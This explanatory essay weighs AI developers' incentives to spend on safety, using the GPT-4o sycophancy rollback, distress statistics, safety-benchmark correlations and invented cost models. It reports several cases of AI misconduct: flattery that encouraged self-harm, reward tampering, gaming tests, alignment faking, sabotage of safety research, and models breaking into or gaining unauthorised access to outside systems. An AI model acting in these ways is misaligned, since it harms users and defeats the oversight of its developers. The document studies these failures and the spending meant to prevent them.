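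### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

The best-documented case of a developer learning from use is the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for encouragement to go hungry, which ChatGPT gave.

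When OpenAI trains an update, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though the individual scores stay the same.

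OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide, and it had no test for flattery that could block a launch. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial was poor at detecting flattery because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings that had probably encouraged the flattery in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

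After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block launches over faults such as deception or a troubling personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.

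Real use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, but its main effect was to persuade OpenAI to act on a danger the company already had reason to suspect. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its own experts had sensed that something was wrong. A good test for flattery might have revealed the problem before release.

The promise to block faulty launches also did little for people using models that had already been released. Bowen Wan, for example, was using another version of GPT-4o when she cut her dose the following January.

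### Distress among millions of users

Six months after the update, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. By then, the company had more than 800 million weekly users (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, some of whom appear in more than one row.

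| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | Fall in poor responses claimed by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% |

A small trial could not have produced these estimates. Among 10,000 volunteers, only about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to establish how the model usually responds to such people. This is good evidence that a developer can learn things from wide use that it would struggle to learn otherwise.

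The estimates are uncertain because the conversations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of 800 million users are in danger, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 799,000 wrongly, so more than half of its alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

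OpenAI's automated tests showed a much larger improvement than clinicians' ratings did. In the automated tests, which used difficult conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, the share of good responses rose from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found 39% fewer poor responses. The two comparisons use different older models, so the results could both be right. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. All the figures come from OpenAI, which chose the test conversations and defined a good response.

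Some of the harm may have come from OpenAI's earlier product decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes the changes as a shift from the company's previous push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. If that push encouraged unhealthy attachment, OpenAI spent part of 2025 learning to repair harm it had helped cause.

Developers also learn from people who deliberately misuse their products. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting on malicious uses it has disrupted. Anthropic published a similar report in August 2025 about a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a filter to detect similar activity. Testers could have discovered beforehand that Claude could write harmful software,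 but they would have struggled more to predict how one person would use it against so many victims.

### What feedback misses

User ratings are a poor way to detect harm that builds slowly. Someone can rate each of a hundred conversations highly and still become lonelier over the year. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A developer could detect slow harm by surveying the same users every few months, but it might release several new models before it had the results.

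Ratings also leave out people who are not using the product. If a stranger uses it to alter a woman's photo, she can't rate the result, but he may rate it highly. Training the model on his rating may make the harm more common. The developer needs another way to hear from her, such as a complaints service open to everyone, and a reason to pay for it.

Users may enjoy the harmful feature, as many did with flattery. Even when they don't, the people who suffer most may not complain, because they stop using the product, become too ill or die. The developer still has their conversations on its servers, but somebody has to look for them.

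When developers learn from harm, later users benefit, but much of the burden falls on the people already hurt. In a medical trial, patients normally agree to take part and know the treatment may fail. Most people who asked ChatGPT for advice in April 2025 did not know they were testing a new version, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. The company has since proposed an early testing stage for volunteers. This would be fairer, but the volunteers may include few of the isolated or ill people whom the model is most likely to harm.

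Outsiders have even less chance to consent. OpenAI learned about weaknesses in its containment from the break-in at Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

### How a safety method became a product method

Training from human feedback began as an answer to a safety problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, wanted a way to direct AI systems towards goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the behaviour they wanted. From the answers, a second program learned to give each clip a score r, such that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

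P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned a high score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for one.

OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 language model and published the results in 2022. People preferred answers from the new model, InstructGPT, to those from the original, even when InstructGPT was more than 100 times smaller. InstructGPT also invented facts less often and wrote somewhat less toxic text, but it was no less biased. OpenAI used the same basic method for ChatGPT later that year.

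In this case, research motivated by long-term risks improved a product. The preparation argument depends on commercial work also benefiting long-term safety, which it sometimes has. For example, the GPT-4o update gave researchers a case of a model that learned to win approval in ways its developer did not want. A much more capable system could do the same by hiding its mistakes, and people might not notice as quickly.

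### What safety scores measure

A developer may appear to make progress on safety when it has mainly built a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen. The term means presenting work that adds little to safety as safety work, to gain a reputation for safety.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used a statistical method to combine these into a single capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test. The correlation between two rankings can run from −100%, when one is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical. They treated anything below 40% as low, while the tests of general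 ability had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
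| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

On the first three tests, a developer can expect a better score simply by building a more capable model. It could then advertise the improvement as safety work. For example, Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for measuring safety with a bias test that had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

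Users still benefit if a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions. But the improvement is weak evidence that the developer has learned anything that will help with long-term risks. The results for flattery are more worrying, since more capable models flattered users more. A developer cannot expect flattery to disappear as its models become more capable, so it has to work on the problem specifically.

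Some of the correlations may have other explanations. Companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, so both scores would rise together even if capability did not cause the improvement. The models were small by today's standards, and newer ones might show a different pattern. The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms rely partly on safety tests, so they may partly reflect how capable a company's models are.

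### Whether everyday fixes prevent deception

Experiments offer better evidence on carry-over when researchers correct an ordinary fault and then look for a more dangerous one. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded bad behaviour. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with the user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to the program that set its reward.

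The model rewrote that program to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, without being trained to. A model that had not been trained on the early tasks never did so in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the first model not to flatter or cheat in those tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but still did so sometimes. In this case, reducing an everyday fault also reduced a more serious one, though the tasks were artificial and the serious fault was rare to begin with.

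Anthropic published a more realistic experiment in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks the company had used for its own products. The model learned to make its programs pass the tests without solving the problems. It also began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as pretending to share its developer's aims and trying to sabotage safety research.

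The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with human feedback, using the kinds of questions people ask a chatbot. Afterwards, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it used tools to carry out tasks. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked much better, and so did preventing the cheating.

These results support both Casper's hope that work on ordinary faults carries over and Christiano's doubts. Customers dislike programs that only pretend to work, so developers already have a commercial reason to prevent this kind of cheating, and preventing it also reduced sabotage. But training that only makes a chatbot polite and careful in conversation may do little for a model that acts on its own. OpenAI's models were acting on their own when they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information about their test.

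Partial success can also be dangerous. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment work creates a false sense of security, which leads people to neglect other precautions. For example, a company that tested Anthropic's experimental model only in conversation might have released it. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and a way to withdraw or restrict a model if serious problems appear later. They also want developers to say whether they expect a safety method to keep working on more capable systems.

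The Future of Life Institute's grades are a weaker hint that work on present-day harms is not enough. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C− for current harms but an F for existential safety. Both companies may do more than they disclose, but the experts evidently did not conclude from a passable record on current harms that the companies were ready for greater dangers.

### Money and researchers

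In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) argued that immediate and long-term safety work hardly competed. She described their budgets as growing and overlapping little. Much of the money for long-term safety came from donors who cared especially about advanced AI and would probably not have paid for research that applied only to current systems. Researchers' motives also differed, so those who cared most about social justice were more likely to study biased software, while those who cared most about the distant future were more likely to study superintelligence.

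Krakovna was more worried about the media, because she thought alarmist articles about superintelligence had led some researchers to dismiss the subject. She said she would be happy if journalists covered only the safety and ethics of existing systems. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that such articles do not make readers less concerned about present-day harm, but their study did not examine the effect on researchers.

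Her argument about donors applies less well to research inside companies, where the same managers set the budget for both kinds of work. A developer facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may hire new staff for child safety, or it may move engineers from long-term research. Moving engineers is quicker because they already know the company's models.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which choice companies make, because developers do not routinely publish how they divide their safety staff and computing power. Figures for the months before and after a scandal would help. If a company added 40 people to work on teenagers' safety and its long-term team stayed at 60, the scandal would have increased the total effort. If the long-term team shrank to 30, that loss would have offset three-quarters of the added staff.

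Some projects avoid much of this conflict. Krakovna cites interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, and adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Both matter for current and future systems. She recommends that researchers work on such problems in today's models while checking whether their methods could still work on much more advanced ones.

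## How much spending the incentives justify

A developer may agree that mitigation brings in money, lessons and trust, yet not know when to stop paying for it. The answer depends on whose gains and losses count, and three standards give very different results:

- The profit standard counts only what the developer itself gains or avoids losing, as Friedman and Jensen would want.
- The preparation standard adds what the developer learns from the work and the credibility it earns.
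- The all-harm standard counts every dollar of harm equally, whoever suffers it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a product does $100 million of harm a year if its developer does nothing about it. The developer fixes the cheapest and commonest faults first, so each further $1 million of mitigation removes roughly a tenth of whatever harm remains. If the developer spends x million dollars a year, the remaining harm in millions is

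H(x) = 100 × e^(−x/10)

Spending $10 million leaves about $37 million of harm, and spending $20 million leaves about $14 million.

The developer bears a share f of the harm through lost customers, lawsuits and the other channels. Under the profit standard, it wants the sum of its spending and its own losses to be as small as possible:

x + f × 100 × e^(−x/10)

It should go on spending while the next dollar saves it more than a dollar, and stop when the next dollar saves it exactly one. The first dollar prevents $10 of harm. After the developer has spent x million, the next dollar prevents only 10 × e^(−x/10) dollars of harm, and the developer saves the fraction f of that. The stopping rule, which economists call the first-order condition, is therefore

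10f × e^(−x/10) = 1

Solving for x gives

x = 10 × ln(10f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If f is 0.2, the developer spends $6.9 million and $50 million of harm remains. If f is 0.1 or less, even the first dollar saves the developer no more than it costs, so the developer spends nothing.

If each dollar of mitigation also returns 30 cents in learning and credibility, the developer needs to recover only 70 cents through avoided losses, so the 1 in the stopping rule becomes 0.7. For the all-harm standard, f becomes 1 because everyone's losses count in full.

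| Standard | Spending if f = 0.2 | Harm that remains | Spending if f = 0.05 | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $6.9 million | $50 million | 0 | $100 million |
| Preparation | $10.5 million | $35 million | 0 | $100 million |
| All harm | $23.0 million | $10 million | $23.0 million | $10 million |

If f is 0.05, the first dollar spent would prevent $10 of harm but save the developer only 50 cents. Learning and credibility would raise the return to 80 cents, still less than the dollar spent.

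With f at 0.2, moving from the profit standard to the all-harm standard would cost $16.1 million more and prevent another $40 million of harm. The developer would recover $8 million of the extra cost and end up $8.1 million worse off, while other people would be $32 million better off.

The all-harm standard still leaves $10 million of harm, because preventing another dollar of harm would cost more than a dollar. If the 30 cents also counted, spending would rise to $26.6 million and $7 million of harm would remain. Anyone who thinks a company must never weigh a death against money will reject all three standards.

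### Companies between the standards

A company's legal form can justify spending more on reducing harm than profit alone would, but less than counting all harm would. Anthropic must weigh profit, its public purpose, and the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Those people include some who never bought anything from it.

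The filing's description of this duty does not set the weights, which greatly affect how much a developer would spend. If the developer in the example counted a dollar of other people's losses as 10 cents of its own, f would in effect rise from 0.2 to 0.28, and the developer would spend $10.3 million. If it counted that dollar as 50 cents, it would spend $17.9 million. A director could defend either amount as striking a balance.

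Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to decide how much to spend on safety. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of the board, and one special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders. Ordinary investors would therefore struggle to remove managers they thought were spending too much on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing because it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to how much weight its managers give safety.

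### A ceiling from computer security

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland modelled how much a company should spend to protect its information. For two broad types of relation between spending and risk, they found that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or roughly 37%, of the loss the company would otherwise expect, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*. The right amount is generally only a small fraction of that loss, according to a summary from their own faculty, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007). The result is relevant to AI because, as Tsoy notes, the formula for accident costs in the model of providers and deployers is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's.

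In the invented example, the developer stays under the ceiling by spending $6.9 million, or 35% of its own expected loss of $20 million. The preparation standard's $10.5 million would exceed the ceiling on its own, but about $3.1 million of it comes back as learning and credibility, so the net cost is just below 37% of the expected loss.

The ceiling applies to the company's own loss, so a developer that bears a fifth of the harm would never spend more than about 7% of the total harm on commercial grounds, provided its mitigation follows a curve of this kind. Some mitigations don't follow such a curve. For example, if a developer can end the harm only by withdrawing a product that earns it $19 million a year, and a partial withdrawal would be useless, it should give up the full $19 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. It would then be spending 95% of its expected loss.

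### Which inputs anyone can measure

The developer knows the direct cost of mitigation most precisely, since it pays the wages and the computing bills. It has a rougher idea of the sales it loses through refusals and delays.

A developer can also measure part of what the money achieves. It might introduce a new filter for a random half of its users and compare the share of dangerous answers in the two halves. This would not show how many injuries the filter prevents, because the link between an answer and an injury is much harder to establish.

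Errors in estimating how much harm spending removes can have odd effects. If each $1 million removed roughly a fifth of the remaining harm instead of a tenth, the developer with f at 0.2 would still spend $6.9 million, but only $25 million of harm would remain instead of $50 million. If each $1 million removed only about a twentieth, the developer would spend nothing. So the same budget can leave very different amounts of harm, and a developer that spends nothing may have no good remedy.

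The estimate of total harm is partly a guess, because it requires putting a money value on a death or a year of loneliness and estimating how many cases never became public. If the true total were $200 million, the profit-maximising spend would double to $13.9 million, and if it were $50 million, the spend would fall to zero.

The share f is also mostly a guess, because settlements are often secret and growth can hide lost sales. Doubling or halving f has the same effects. The British study of financial firms suggests that f is much higher for harm to customers than for harm to outsiders. The value of f can exceed 1, because it compares the developer's loss with everyone's harm. A chatbot's crude joke, for example, may hurt its maker more through bad publicity than it hurts the people who read it. With f at 1.5, the developer would spend $27.1 million, more than it would under the all-harm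 standard.

Governments can change f from one year to the next. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on the claim. But a state can sue when the people harmed have too little money, or each lost too little, to bring their own suits. If such suits raised f from 0.05 to 0.2, the developer in the example would spend $6.9 million instead of nothing.

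The 30 cents for learning and credibility is the weakest input. Nobody has measured this return, and it probably falls as spending rises, because a developer learns more from the first investigation of a fault than from the tenth. If the developer learned only from the first $5 million of mitigation, it would stop spending at $6.9 million, just as it would without the 30 cents. The lessons would still be valuable, but they would come from work that already paid for itself.

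### Counting reputation twice

Reputation can be counted twice. Customers who stay because they trust the developer reduce its losses from a scandal, so f already includes the effect of their trust. A safety manager who wants a larger budget may list the same trust again as credibility.

Suppose that 20 of the 30 cents are future sales to customers whose departure f already includes. The true extra return is then 10 cents, and the developer should spend $8.0 million. Counting those sales twice raises the budget to $10.5 million, almost a third more.

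One way to avoid counting a benefit twice is to write down who would behave differently and what they would do. A bank's decision to renew its contract belongs in f. An official's belief in a warning about a future model belongs under credibility, as long as the calculation has not already counted the fine that the same official might have imposed. Similarly, if what a developer learns from this year's work makes next year's filters cheaper, the saving belongs in either this year's return or next year's lower costs, but not both.

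The all-harm standard has a similar problem. When a court orders a developer to pay victims $5 million, the payment transfers money between them, so it should not count as a further $5 million of harm. When customers leave a developer, a rival gains much of the lost profit, so not all of that loss should count as harm either.

### Three products

The example so far covers one product and one kind of victim. The table extends the example to three cases, each with $100 million of unmitigated harm. The shares are again invented, and the 30 cents count only under the preparation standard.

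| Case | Share f | Profit | Preparation | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid business product | 0.6 | $17.9 million | $21.5 million | $23.0 million |
| Free companion chatbot | 0.15 | 0 | $2.2 million | $19.0 million |
| Harm spread over society | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | $23.0 million |

Business customers can test the product, claim under a contract and leave, so the profit standard comes fairly close to the all-harm standard. But the average share of harm that the developer bears can obscure large differences between groups. Suppose $75 million of the harm falls on employers who use the product to screen applicants, and who can make the developer bear 80% of it. The other $25 million falls on rejected applicants, who can't make the developer pay anything. The average share is still 0.6.

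If one mitigation protects both groups equally, the developer spends $17.9 million and about $17 million of harm remains. If each group needs its own mitigation, the developer spends the same amount on employers and nothing on applicants. In that case $37.5 million of harm remains, and applicants bear two-thirds of it.

For the companion chatbot, each dollar spent on mitigation is assumed to lose the developer another 50 cents in advertising revenue, because safer conversations are shorter. The first dollar costs $1.50 in total and saves $1.50, so the developer has no reason to spend anything. Without that lost revenue, it would spend $4.1 million. The all-harm figure of $19.0 million counts the lost conversations as a real loss. If those conversations did users no good, the figure should be $23.0 million.

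When harm is spread over society, learning and credibility would have to return more than 80 cents on the dollar before the developer spent anything. They may well return less than usual, because the developer learns little from harm that nobody reports, and preventing it impresses few people. The harm estimate is also least reliable here. The all-harm standard justifies spending $23.0 million only if somebody can show that the damage to, say, public information amounts to $100 million.

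### The last dollar on long-term risk

A developer that fears a catastrophe could also spend money on preventing one. It should compare how much good an extra dollar would do there with how much it would do against present-day harms, because the first few dollars spent on almost any safety work look worthwhile.

Let m be the present-day harm, in dollars, that one more dollar of mitigation prevents. Let L be the harm that one more dollar of long-term research prevents on average, counting a small cut in the chance of a disaster in proportion to the disaster's size. Carry-over, c, is the fraction of L that the dollar of present-day work also achieves. Present-day work deserves the dollar if

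m + c × L > L

which is the same as m > (1 − c) × L. If L is 4 and c is 0.3, m has to exceed 2.8. In the example, m falls to 2.8 when the developer has spent $12.7 million. With no carry-over, the developer would stop at $9.2 million.

This comparison leaves out the money that comes back. With f at 0.2, the last dollar of the $12.7 million saves the developer 56 cents, which it could spend on long-term research. Each dollar of harm prevented is then worth 80 cents to other people, plus 20 cents that the developer can turn into L times as much long-term benefit. The balance point becomes

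m × (1 − f + f × L) = (1 − c) × L

and the developer should spend $17.4 million on present-day harm.

On this reasoning, even a developer that cared only about long-term risk should spend $10.5 million. The last dollar would return 70 cents in cash and 30 cents' worth of long-term progress, so long-term work would lose nothing. The amount is the same as under the preparation standard because carry-over replaces the 30 cents for learning and credibility.

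The argument fails if the developer can't turn cash into more long-term research. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so money was not its scarcest resource. Experienced researchers and computing power are harder to buy. If present-day work takes the time of a researcher nobody can replace, the simple comparison applies, and with L above about 14, even the first hour on present-day harm is worth less than an hour on long-term risk.

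People can reach almost any answer by choosing a different L. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and $1 billion of research lowers its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The research prevents $10 of expected harm per dollar. If it lowers the probability by only 0.001 percentage points, it prevents $1 per dollar. No experiment can tell these two cases apart. Estimates of c have a little more support, because researchers have tested whether training against everyday faults also reduces sabotage.

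Computing for present-day work need not come from long-term safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a period of very rapid progress in which a developer divides its computing between customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes catastrophe less likely. Extra computing for safety can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it prolongs exposure to the dangers of each stage and makes customers wait for better models.

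If customers stand to gain more than a certain amount when the period of rapid progress ends, the developer should take computing from them alone, because they would lose too much from a delay. Otherwise, it should take computing from capability research as well. In Gan's baseline simulation, taking computing from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows capability research.

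These percentages depend on the settings Gan chose, and the safety research in the model is aimed at preventing catastrophe. But the model weakens the argument that a developer must sacrifice long-term research whenever it spends more on its present users. The developer could instead accept a slower chatbot or a later product launch.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders can compare these sums with only a few published figures. The clearest is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April 2026 the company began a push to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early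 summer. Anthropic disclosed the move on 31 August.

If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and stayed away for three months, the transfer cost about $19 million in staff time. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The staff cost would equal about 0.2% of that. Pausing the features may have cost much more, but nobody outside the company can estimate how much.

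The number of engineers is also a poor measure of how much harm they prevented. Some of their work protected customers' data, which reduces present-day harm directly, and some protected the models from theft, which matters to Anthropic's business and to long-term risk. The figure does not include how many people already worked in these areas or how many the company needed.

The push did not cover every danger either. On 30 July Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic admitted, "What this work missed was evaluations."

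Headcounts leave out work that takes time instead of staff. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after finding signs of cheating. In April, it froze changes to the tasks its models practise on for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Customers would probably never have connected these faults with any harm they later suffered, so the company is unlikely to have been responding to complaints.

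*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring, measured against the computing used by the monitored models. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* states that AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment, but the article explains that OpenAI was not describing 20% of its chips, budget or researchers. If the monitored models used a quarter of the company's computing, the monitoring would add only 5% to the total.

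A company may also deliver a smaller share than it promised, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. "Safety" can also cover different things, and Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable.

Total spending and total harm prevented don't show how much harm the next dollar would prevent. In the worked example, the developer that spends $6.9 million prevents $50 million of harm, or about $7 for every dollar spent. It could truthfully advertise that ratio without mentioning that another dollar would prevent $5 of harm, and that it stopped because it would recover only $1 of that $5.

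Delay may be the largest cost, and safety budgets don't include it. OpenAI said in November 2026, when its revenue was about $10 billion a quarter, that its new safety requirements slow the release of its models. If a new model would raise revenue by 2%, each month of delay would cost roughly $67 million in sales, nearly three times the yearly spending recommended under the all-harm standard in the example.
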